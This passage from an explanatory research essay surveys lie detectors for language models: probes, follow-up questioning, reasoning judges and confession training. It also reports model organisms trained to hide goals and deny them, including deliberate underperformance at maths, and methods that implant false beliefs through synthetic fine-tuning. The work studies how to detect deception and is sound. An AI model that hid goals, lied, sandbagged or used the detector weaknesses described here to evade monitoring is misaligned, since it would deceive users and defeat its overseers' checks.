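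The two thresholds can differ a lot, because pooling gives long replies more weight. For example, 95 long replies might have 500 pieces of text each and low scores, while five short replies have 10 pieces each and high scores. The short replies contain about 0.1% of the text but make up 5% of the replies. A threshold that 1% of the pieces exceed could therefore flag all five short replies, five times the intended rate.

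Correcting the threshold lowered the catch rate on the same role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The probe's scores didn't change, so it ranked lies and honest answers as before. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small choices, such as which layer to use, could change the catch rate considerably.

### Unrelated questions

The classifier in *How to Catch an AI Liar* uses the model's replies to follow-up questions, not its activations. After a suspicious answer, the researchers asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation after each one so that the replies could not influence each other. Of these, 24 were about lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?", and 10 were about simple facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 were ambiguous or meaningless, including one in an invented language. A logistic regression then converted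 the replies into a probability that the earlier answer was a lie.

The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which they had instructed to lie or to be honest. The classifier was almost perfect on new topics. In role-played situations that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to, such as selling a phone with a poor battery, the classifier's AUROC was 0.76. When a user suggested a wrong answer and the model agreed, the AUROC was only 0.42. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies raised the AUROC to 0.74.

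In the same paper, the classifier's output across a range of prompts correlated strongly with how likely the model was to lie in its next replies (between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the type of question). The classifier therefore seems to detect a disposition to go on lying more than the lie itself. Model B has no such disposition, so it should pass. This fits the earlier finding that inserting wrong answers into a truthful model's conversation did not trigger the detector.

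Model C is harder to predict. The classifier caught models that lied about only one topic, with an AUROC of 0.98. But it can miss a lie if the model is told afterwards to answer truthfully for the rest of the conversation. It can also raise a false alarm when a prompt tells the model to lie, before the model has answered.

### Asking "did you lie?"

Asking GPT-3.5 whether it had just lied was useless because it never answered that it had. Cooney and colleagues' did-you-lie probe uses the same question but reads the model's activation at the word "yes" or "no" instead of relying on the answer itself.

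To train the probe, the researchers asked a model which country a famous city is in. The system prompt told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie. The researchers then asked the model whether it had lied in its last message. An honest model and one that stands by its lie both answer "no", so the probe can't succeed by detecting that word alone. The researchers kept only questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, and discarded cases where an honest model falsely confessed.

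Models B and C both say "no" when asked whether they lied about Sydney. The probe should give model B a low score, because its reply is sincere, like the denials in the honest training examples, and model C a high score. The wording of the question made little difference. Across the models tested, median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for "did you lie?" and 0.79 both for asking whether the answer was honest and for asking whether it was truthful.

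### A judge that reads the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read it. Cooney and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge. They removed the system prompt so the judge couldn't see any instruction to lie, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model was lying. A rating of 8 or more counted as a detection.

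If model C writes in its reasoning that the capital is Canberra but that it will answer Sydney, the judge has clear evidence of a lie. If C keeps this out of its reasoning, the judge sees what it sees from model B, a confident and consistent mistake.

Unlike a probe, a judge can draw on its own store of facts, so it can recognise that Sydney is the wrong answer and might wrongly infer that model B was lying. A test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which doesn't write out its reasoning, gives indirect evidence about whether this happens. The test used true and false answers to trivia questions, so a judge that flagged every false answer would have had a balanced accuracy close to 1. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.53. It could presumably have answered many of the questions itself, so it doesn't seem to treat a wrong answer alone as definite evidence of lying, and it would probably not flag model B. The score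 also shows how little it can detect without any reasoning to read. On most of the reasoning models, it scored above 0.9.

### Models trained to confess

Another option is to train the model to report on itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) announced an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on various tasks by rewarding good results. A quarter of the time, the training instead applied to a report that GPT-5 wrote after the task on whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy. A follow-up post by Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, adds a preliminary comparison with monitoring the model's reasoning.

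A model can confess only to faults that it recognises. Model C could report that it believed the capital was Canberra but gave a different answer. Model B would correctly report that it had answered honestly. Better training in confession wouldn't change that, because model B didn't lie and doesn't recognise its mistake.

A model may also be unable to recognise what it did in cases that researchers label as lying. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, includes a test where earlier examples teach a model that the answer marked with a star is correct. The model then picks a starred wrong answer and justifies it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues labelled these explanations as lies, but suggest that the model may have no access to what determined its answer and may be making up a plausible reason. If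 so, the model is closer to being honestly mistaken about itself, and training it to confess would require information it doesn't have.

In their main experiment, they trained models to say whether the models had lied. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models, in 12 settings that included contradicting known facts, denying abilities and agreeing with a mistaken user. They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types and tested them on both halves. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than without the fine-tuning.

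Detectors worked mainly in settings that resembled the ones they were trained on. For example, detectors trained on one kind of denied ability worked on deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. The detectors had probably learned the surface features of each setting. Much larger models did well without fine-tuning, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Across model sizes, asking a model whether another AI had lied worked better than asking it about itself. This suggests that much of the evidence was in the transcript and that finding it did not require introspection.

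Self-reports can also include false confessions. When Cooney and colleagues asked about four more hidden behaviours, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two ordinary Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

### Lies on request and lies instilled by training

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors: the Apollo probe, the unrelated-questions detector (with 50 questions and answer probabilities), the did-you-lie probe and the reasoning judge. Their first test, Varied Deception, used trivia questions with 64 prompts that led models to lie through pressure, role-play or direct instruction, and another 64 that encouraged honesty. Half of the prompts for lying also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged.

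They ran this test on 31 openly available models with 2 billion to a trillion weights. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general capability index. This is encouraging, although the researchers caution that some role-play prompts may have changed what the model believed, in which case its answers were not lies.

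The second test used their 13 model organisms, which hide a behaviour and deny it. Here the three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
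| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

These figures are medians. The judge did best on the trained lies, at 0.82, but the researchers selected these models in a way that favours a detector that reads reasoning.

On trained lies, the Apollo probe's AUROC was still 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was close to guessing. The researchers had set its threshold using replies to everyday requests, and that threshold was badly placed for questions about a model's own behaviour. A better threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, but finding one requires labelled lies of the right kind.

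To test whether training caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues prompted the original Qwen 3.5 model to hide its belief about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5, so they failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its weaker result on the trained versions.

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a similar result with Liars' Bench, which includes both prompted and trained lies. According to Cooney and colleagues, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

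### The same denial as a lie and as the truth

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results from several of the same models. They used the seven trained models based on Qwen 3.6 and added one of their own, which secretly recommends Bird Labs to business customers. They asked each model about its own hidden goal, which it falsely denied having, and about the other models' goals, which it truthfully denied having. Denying a particular goal was therefore a lie only when the model had that goal.

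They trained their probes on 163,016 conversations that themselves show whether a statement is false. In many of these, the model gives a true or false answer and then replies "Yes" or "No" to a question about its honesty. All four combinations appear, so neither word by itself is a sign of lying. Their most flexible probe, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six of the model's layers across the whole last exchange, while the did-you-lie probe reads one layer at one word.

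To score a denial, they removed the model's written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the answer both ways:

contrast = score with "Yes" − score with "No"

The contrast should be high after a lie, when "Yes" is false and "No" is true, and low after an honest denial. Subtracting the scores removes anything that shifts both equally, such as the topic. The last column below shows the share of lies caught at a false-positive rate of at most 2%.

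| What the model hides | AUROC | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| It recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% |
| It steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% |
| It flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| It invents citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| It promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% |
| It assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| It assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
| It does badly at maths in English | 0.63 | 5% |

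The paired AUROC of 0.995 quoted earlier came from the Bird Labs model, where the probe works best. On most of the other models, the probe ranks lies well but misses at least half of them at this threshold. A much simpler method compares the probabilities that the model gives to admitting and denying the lie. It did about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe.

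Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their axial probe with the did-you-lie probe, using honest answers to control questions similar to those in the earlier study. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the did-you-lie probe. They estimate that the axial probe's design accounts for 0.09 to 0.21 of this difference, depending on which single layer they compare it with. The comparison is uneven because they used only the Qwen 3.6 models and kept the model's written reasoning, including its hidden goal, in the transcript. Still, the results show that the failures of simpler probes don't establish a general limit on detecting trained lies.

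However, the honest denials in these tests are also true, so the tests have no equivalent of model B. A probe that tracked the truth about the model's goals would do just as well as one that tracked what the model believed about them.

The maths model's denials may be closer to honest mistakes. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it out of context. When they first had it answer a maths question in its usual way, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, as one would expect if the example had reminded the model of its behaviour. If so, many of its earlier denials were sincere but false, and the probe was right not to flag them. But the evidence is mixed, because the researchers had kept only denials where the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden behaviour. They suspect that the wording of this reasoning may have made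 the probe less accurate, since the model tends to write "I am trained to" underperform rather than that it does underperform.

### Role-play, fiction and other false alarms

A detector that has learned to recognise deceptive behaviour may also respond to deception that the model is only depicting. Hopkins and colleagues asked models to continue an essay arguing that birds aren't real and to play a drug company spokesman who blames a contamination recall on packaging. They consider their labels for these cases uncertain because playing a character may not be lying.

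The same difficulty would apply to fiction. If a user asks for a scene in which a con artist sells a fake diamond, the model writes lines it knows are false, but it isn't trying to convince the user of anything. The Apollo probe was trained on instructions to deceive, which are similar to instructions to write such a character, so it could plausibly flag the scene. That would be a false alarm for a user who wanted to know whether the model was misleading them.

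### Honest mistakes are missing from the tests

These studies differ in how they choose their test examples, but they either exclude honest mistakes or don't score them separately:

| Test | What it includes | Honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Catch an AI Liar* | Questions the model answers correctly when asked normally, and invented facts stated in the prompt | Excluded |
| Cooney and colleagues, prompted lies | Trivia the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt | Excluded |
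| Cooney and colleagues, trained lies | Denials of a trained behaviour, and honest answers to control questions | None intended |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden goals | False denials of the model's own goal, and true denials of other goals | None intended |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hinted exam questions | Questions the model answers the same way ten times out of ten | Possible, but not separated |
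| Hopkins and colleagues | Answers compared with the model's neutral answer, then checked by a judge | Possible, but not separated |

The hinted exam questions are an exception, because the filter requires a stable answer but it does not have to be correct. After establishing the model's usual answer, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a note giving the option that the answer key marked as correct. If the model switched from its usual answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. If the note matched its usual answer and the model repeated it, they counted the answer as honest, even if it was wrong.

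On the larger models, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies and flagged at most 7% of the honest answers. Some of the honest answers probably stated settled false beliefs, and the low false alarm rate suggests that the probe did not flag most of these either. But there may have been too few of them to affect the rate. Some answers labeled as lies may also have been sincere, because a model might change its belief after seeing the answer listed in the key.

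Hopkins and colleagues state that honest mistakes are not lies. But in their instructions to their judge, GPT-5, they also listed making a factually incorrect statement as a type of lie, and told it not to infer intent. Model B's answer fits both the rule about honest mistakes and the rule about incorrect statements. The judge also saw information about how each example was made, which may have helped it choose between the two. About 25% of the labels changed after this check, and they say the boundary between deception and error is often ambiguous.

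Errors in an answer key can let honest mistakes into a test unnoticed. One part of Liars' Bench uses questions about hazardous science that the model answers correctly, according to the key, in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key for the Llama-3.3-70B examples. The checking model disagreed with the key on 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If the key is wrong, an answer labelled honest because it matches the key is really an honest mistake, and an answer labelled a lie may be correct. The checking model can also be wrong, and Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the key's errors affected the published scores.

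A detector's published accuracy is therefore almost no guide to how often it flags honest mistakes, and that rate can greatly affect how many of its flags are false alarms. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 9,000 are sincere and right, 950 are honest mistakes and 50 are lies. A detector catches 80% of the lies and flags 1% of the sincere right answers. Its balanced accuracy on a test without honest mistakes is 0.895, however many honest mistakes it would flag. If it flags 1% of them, it flags about 140 answers, of which 40 are lies. If it flags half of them, it flags 605 answers, of which 40 are still lies.

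## Experiments in which a model is made to believe something false

Researchers can create honest mistakes for their tests by training or prompting a model to accept a false claim. Because they choose the claim, they know both the truth and the belief they tried to create. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 claims and then tested how deeply the models believed them. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C).

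### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four grades by how plausible a model was likely to find them. Two of the grades depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends.

| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
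| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

The cake claim is graded egregious, as is one about a supersonic honeybee. The model's training data contains a lot of text that contradicts such claims. The data probably also includes the fact that Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but the opposite result would not contradict how the world works. The data contains nothing about events after the training cutoff.

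For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including evidence for it and some of its consequences. A model told only that gravity follows an inverse cube law would have to guess whether a year was still the same length.

They then tried three ways of implanting the claims, mostly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and one claim at a time:

1. **Prompting.** Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 system prompts that argued for the claim as convincingly as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.
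2. **Editing the weights.** A method called AlphaEdit finds a layer where the model stores a fact and changes the weights there, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. It handles one short statement at a time, so the researchers broke each description into single claims.
3. **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** A model wrote 40,000 documents that treat the claim as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

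### Whether the model uses the claim

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should apply that belief to related tasks as well as repeat the number. To test this, the researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The budget depends on the claim only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

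Prompted and fine-tuned models used the claims in most of these tasks, although less reliably when the claims were egregious, while edited models mostly didn't. The fine-tuned models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, though all the training documents were in English.

A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the same description answered direct questions about the false claim roughly as well as one trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at using the claim elsewhere. Direct questions would therefore be a poor way to check whether training had implanted a belief.

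### Whether the claim survives a challenge

Slocum and colleagues next tried to persuade the models to abandon the claims. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the error in a text that stated the claim. In a third, another model argued against the claim for four turns.

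Prompted models often dropped their false claims. When asked about Kansas after the warning about false training, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment. After the same warning, the fine-tuned model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. Fine-tuned models generally kept their false claims in all three tests, except for some egregious ones. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. That model has no single stable belief about gravity, so its wrong answers are hard to classify as honest mistakes.

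More reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text). In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F. At most 10% of its reasoning switched between the false claim and the true one.

A model could pass many of these tests by pretending. To check for this, the researchers told the original model to pretend that each claim was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause harm. The original model abandoned the subtle claims and the claims about events before the cutoff much more often than the fine-tuned models did. This suggests that the fine-tuned models weren't just pretending.

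However, the fine-tuned models often accepted a detailed description of the real world when a simulated web search returned one. The original model shifted about as far toward the false description when the search returned that instead, so this seems to reflect how readily models accept documents they are shown. It is only weak evidence that the fine-tuned models had doubted their claims all along.

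### What standard truth probes return

In models made to believe something false, truth and belief conflict, which they usually don't in the data used to train truth probes. Slocum and colleagues first trained a standard probe on facts they had not tampered with. They recorded activations at layer 35 of each altered Llama-3.3-70B, using 200 true and false statements that assigned real things to categories, such as calling a named airline a company or a plant.

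They then took 40 multiple-choice questions about each implanted claim and completed each question twice, once with the false answer and once with the true one. A question counted as evidence of belief only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

For most claims, the probe usually made both mistakes, whether the researchers had used prompting or fine-tuning. The main exceptions were the most egregious claims. The probe had learned from correct labels and still followed the implanted belief, as one would expect if known truths and believed falsehoods look alike at that layer. (The results were weaker when the statements appeared in ordinary conversation, but the probe also misread many statements there in the unaltered model.)

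If this probe were used as a lie detector on the model trained to believe that the Kansas amendment passed, it would accept the false answer and probably flag the correct one. Both results would be right for a lie detector, because only the correct answer contradicts what the model believes.

Haralambiev (2026) argues similarly that probes can catch a model that knows it is misbehaving but miss one that believes its behaviour is right.

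### A reading of "true" from a model that was only prompted

According to Slocum and colleagues, a high error rate on these probes suggests that a model genuinely believes the implanted claims. This inference is unsafe because, in their own experiments, prompted models also had high error rates yet often dropped the claims when challenged.

One explanation is that the prompted model still represented the truth internally and the probe failed to detect it. The probe might have responded to what the prompt presented as true, or to what the model was expected to say. If so, it would fail to flag a prompted model's lie for the same reason that it fails to flag a fine-tuned model's honest mistake.

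Another explanation is that the prompt temporarily changed the model's belief and the challenge reversed the change. When the researchers added the warning about false training, the probe's readings fell much more for prompted claims than for fine-tuned ones. That would make sense if the probe were tracking a belief that depended on the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues' criteria allow for such beliefs, but a belief that disappears after a short warning hardly holds across contexts.

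Whether the prompted model was lying depends on which of these explanations is correct, and the probe can't show which one is. Tests of use can't either, because prompted models also did well on those. Only the challenges clearly separated the two groups.

The result also seems to conflict with *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, where a persona prompt did little to change how the same Llama model represented the persona's false claims. But the prompts were very different. Telling a model to play Darwin gives it no reason to think that the aether exists, whereas Slocum and colleagues used prompts that argued for a specific claim, and picked the best of 20. Prompts may therefore differ in how much they change a probe's reading, so a finding about one kind of prompt may not apply to another.

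### Stricter probes, trained on the implanted claims

The standard probe's training data contained no false statements that the model believed, but Slocum and colleagues included some in their second test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and added 20 ordinary facts that they had not implanted. They then trained linear probes at layer 15 to separate the true statements from the false ones, using correct labels throughout. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, so it could not succeed by memorising the answer.

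The toy model used earlier for truth probes shows what this test can detect. Suppose the activation is 1 when the model believes a statement and −1 when it rejects it. The model believes the true answer for 40 of the 60 facts and the false answer for the other 20. If the activation contains nothing else, the averages over all 60 are:

- true answers: (40 × 1 + 20 × (−1)) / 60 = 1/3
- false answers: (40 × (−1) + 20 × 1) / 60 = −1/3

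The difference is 2/3, so the probe's score still tracks the model's belief. An implanted falsehood has an activation of 1 and scores 2/3, so the probe classifies it as true.

Now suppose the activation has a second number, which is 1 for true answers and −1 for false ones. The averages become (1/3, 1) and (−1/3, −1), and their difference is (2/3, 2). An implanted falsehood is at (1, −1), so its score is:

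(2/3 × 1) + (2 × −1) = −4/3

The probe now classifies it as "false". If a stricter probe detects the implanted falsehoods, it is therefore detecting something besides belief. If it misses them, it has detected no such sign, or at least none that the claims share.

The real probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including most of the egregious and subtle ones, but they missed all of those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

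The misses on events after the cutoff are less informative, because the model had never read what really happened and so had no stored truth for a probe to find. It is also unclear exactly what these claims were. The published list includes an attack on two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which did happen. A footnote indicates that the researchers started from real events and implanted versions in which those events did not occur, so some entries may describe the real event instead of the implanted claim.

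The three misses before the cutoff are better evidence for the strong conclusion, that a model's internal state gives no further information about whether a claim is true once we know what the model believes. The model had probably read the correct account of these events, and fine-tuning seems to have left no sign of it that the probe could use. But three claims is a very small sample, and the test covered one layer of one small model. The probe also relied on a sign common to many claims, so it would have missed a trace of the truth about Kansas that looked nothing like a trace of the truth about cakes.

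### What the stricter probes may have detected

The stricter probes caught some of the claims, but Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model secretly knew these were false. A model can represent two beliefs differently because it learned them from different kinds of text, without doubting either.

The researchers also implanted 20 true facts, because a probe that detected only recent synthetic training would wrongly classify the model's true answers about them as false. When the researchers left these facts out of the probes' training, the probes caught more of the events before the cutoff. Part of what separates these claims from ordinary knowledge is therefore a trace of the training itself.

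The true facts may not have removed all of it. To see what one of these probes relied on, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into features that people can often interpret. Some of the 20 most important features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as one would expect of a truth probe. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as how long a snail would take to go round the moon, or to whether something was normal or surprising.

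The last kind probably comes from the synthetic training documents. These contained words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, perhaps because a model asked to write about a strange fact tends to remark on how strange it is. A probe could then pick out the cake claim because the model had learned it as a surprising fact about baking. The implanted true facts would control for this only if their documents expressed as much surprise.

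The models' answers suggest the same thing. When the researchers asked the models whether they held any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim. A person can likewise find it surprising that octopuses have three hearts and still be sincere in saying so.

The reason a probe works would not matter for error detection if the same sign also marked errors from ordinary training. The sign probably doesn't mark them, because each implanted claim is taught with 40,000 synthetic documents written in an astonished tone, and mistakes picked up from the web are not. A probe that learned the style of those documents would catch the implanted claims and miss model B.

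### Looking for words such as "false" and "wrong"

A method that doesn't learn from the implanted claims avoids part of this problem. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for signs that a model registered a claim as false while reading it. They mainly aimed to train one model to believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt, since fine-tuning a new model for every false belief is expensive.

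The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation partway through the model would affect its final output and expresses that effect as a ranked list of words. At each layer, they counted how many of the top ten words came from a fixed list of terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese. They fitted the lens on the original Qwen3-8B, using a small set of general texts, so the lens could not have learned the style of the synthetic documents.

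The readings below come from the end of the tag, where the model has just read the whole claim. They are averages over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Fine-tuned on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on one false claim | False claims implanted in other models | 0.324 |
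| Trained to accept tagged claims | A new false claim | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | A true claim | 0.010 |

Each of 25 separate runs fine-tuned the original model on 10,000 documents about one false claim, training it to believe that claim. Words for falsity appeared when the original model read a false claim. When a fine-tuned model read the claim it had been trained to believe, the reading for those words was as low as the original model's reading for true claims.

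This is what an honest mistake should look like if the model does not internally represent the statement as false. However, Sutradhar and Roger found that training also lowers the readings in general. They put simple false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection in the system prompt without the tag, so the models had no special reason to accept them. The original model averaged 1.74 falsity words, while the models trained to accept tagged claims averaged 0.31 to 0.34. The low readings from those models may therefore partly reflect a loss of sensitivity to falsehood. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave much the same results, which makes it less likely that the old lens had stopped working.

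The models fine-tuned on a single claim are a better comparison, because a general loss of sensitivity should affect all false claims alike. These models gave 0.006 for their own claim and 0.324 for others, so something had changed specifically for the claim they learned.

It is less clear that the readings measure how firmly a model holds a claim. Sutradhar and Roger had a user object twice to each false claim and recorded how often the model still asserted it:

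| Model | Kept the claim after two objections | Rank correlation between falsity reading and keeping the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the claim in its prompt | 0.6% | Too few cases |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | 47% | 0.03 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 55% | −0.37 |

If a high falsity reading meant that the model doubted a claim, claims with higher readings should have been easier to dislodge. They were, but only after reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning where it came from. Before that, the readings did not predict which claims the model would keep.

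Reinforcement learning also makes the behaviour harder to interpret. The reward covered the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claims any more than before. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge this, and looked at activations partly for that reason. But a lack of falsity words doesn't prove belief either, because a model could represent doubt in a form the word list doesn't cover.

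Larger models may also be harder to persuade this way. After training on thousands of claims, Qwen3.6-27B followed about 90% of new ones, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt was at most 20%. Most of its apparent belief was a willingness to go along with the tag.

### How closely implanted beliefs resemble ordinary errors

When fine-tuning succeeds in making a model believe something false, the result resembles an honest mistake in the ways that matter most for lie detection. The model asserts the false claim in several languages, reasons from it, defends it and represents it much as it represents known truths. These cases are a fair stand-in for settled false beliefs, but not for slips or guesses, because fine-tuning is meant to produce a firm and consistent answer.

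The ways they differ from ordinary errors matter more when the aim is to find out whether errors leave an internal trace:

- **The model usually knew the truth first.** Qwen3-32B still treated 350°F as common advice for cakes. A model that never learned a fact has no earlier knowledge to leave behind, so a probe might find less in an ordinary error than in an implanted one.
- **The training is concentrated and unusually consistent.** Thousands of documents about one claim make the model bring it up in unrelated conversations, although mixing in web pages and masking a marker at the start of each document reduced this. Ordinary training text is more likely to contain both the error and its correction.
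- **The training affects other beliefs.** Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.008. After fine-tuning on a single false claim, the average was 0.343, though the models remained about as confident as before that real things were real.

The last finding is a particular problem for probes. If implanting one belief makes a model more likely to accept invented minerals as real, its activations on many kinds of false statements may also have changed. A probe result from that model would then reflect both the wider change and the new belief.

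Whether a model believes a claim also depends on how it learns it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and designed to make models believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. They also trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend the claim was true, and it stopped asserting the claim without those instructions. Someone who used this second method to create honest mistakes would instead get a model that was role-playing, and a detector that flagged its statements as lies might be right.

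Both studies looked at whether models represent implanted claims as true. Neither ran a deception probe or a follow-up questioner on these models, so they test only one of the main kinds of lie detector. Researchers could easily compare the original Llama model (model C), told to mislead a user by saying that cakes bake at 450°F, with the fine-tuned model (model B), which says the same thing by mistake. Each model's belief is known, and a good lie detector should flag only model C. The researchers would also need a copy of the model fine-tuned on true claims, to check that a low score for model B came from its belief and not from the extra training.

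## Whether a model's internal state shows errors it does not recognise

Implanted beliefs carry traces of the unusual training that produced them, so studying them can't show whether ordinary errors leave traces too. If model B learned its false belief about Sydney from ordinary text, its activations when it gives that answer might still differ from its activations when it answers correctly. This is the main objection to the strong conclusion, which requires that a model's internal state contain no information about the truth beyond what the model believes.

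Researchers look for signs of unrecognised errors in a model's internal state using correctness probes, which they train on answers marked right or wrong with an answer key. Most users wouldn't mind that these probes aren't lie detectors if they caught honest mistakes. Whether they do seems to depend on the kind of error.

### Slips, guesses and settled false beliefs

A model might give the wrong capital for Australia for at least three reasons:

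- **A slip:** the model has the fact but fails to use it. It says "Canberra" when asked directly, but names Sydney while planning a complicated trip.
- **A guess:** the model lacks the fact and picks a plausible city.
- **A settled false belief:** the model treats Sydney as the capital steadily, confidently and across contexts.

Model B's answer is the clearest kind of honest mistake because it comes from a settled false belief. A guess involves little belief of any kind, and researchers disagree about whether a slip can count as a lie. The objection is strongest for slips, because a model that has the right fact may well show some trace of it, and weakest for settled false beliefs.

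Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test that separates slips from missing knowledge. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a question might describe someone who could be either Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, then add that this person did not formulate special relativity. A model that answers "Einstein" may have failed to use the clue, or it may lack the knowledge that the theory was his. To tell which, the researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist.

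The tests covered GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, each at two levels of reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In 36% to 80% of a model's errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly, and in at most 5.5% it had answered both wrongly. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level made no errors.

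Many of these errors are therefore slips. But Hu and colleagues designed the questions to provoke slips, so the shares don't show how common slips are in everyday use. The remaining errors, where a model got one of the two separate questions wrong, could be guesses or false beliefs.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted errors on four benchmarks, including this one. For the scientist and trivia questions, they first asked the model about each fact separately and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly it favoured the right answer over a wrong one. They then repeated the original question six times.

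- Below 0.25, they labelled the error "wrong knowledge", which is close to a settled false belief.
- Between 0.25 and 0.75, they labelled it "knowledge deficit", or a guess.
- Above 0.75, the model had the fact. If it still got the original question wrong at least twice in six attempts, the error was a slip.

They further divided slips into "context distraction", when at least five attempts failed, and "unstable inference", when two to four did. The table combines both categories.

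| Benchmark | Errors sorted | Settled false belief | Guess | Slip | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 500 | 47.6% | 37.4% | 13.6% | 1.4% |
| Scientist QA | 1,334 | 5.4% | 43.0% | 50.0% | 1.6% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 471 | 7.2% | 21.0% | 67.1% | 4.7% |
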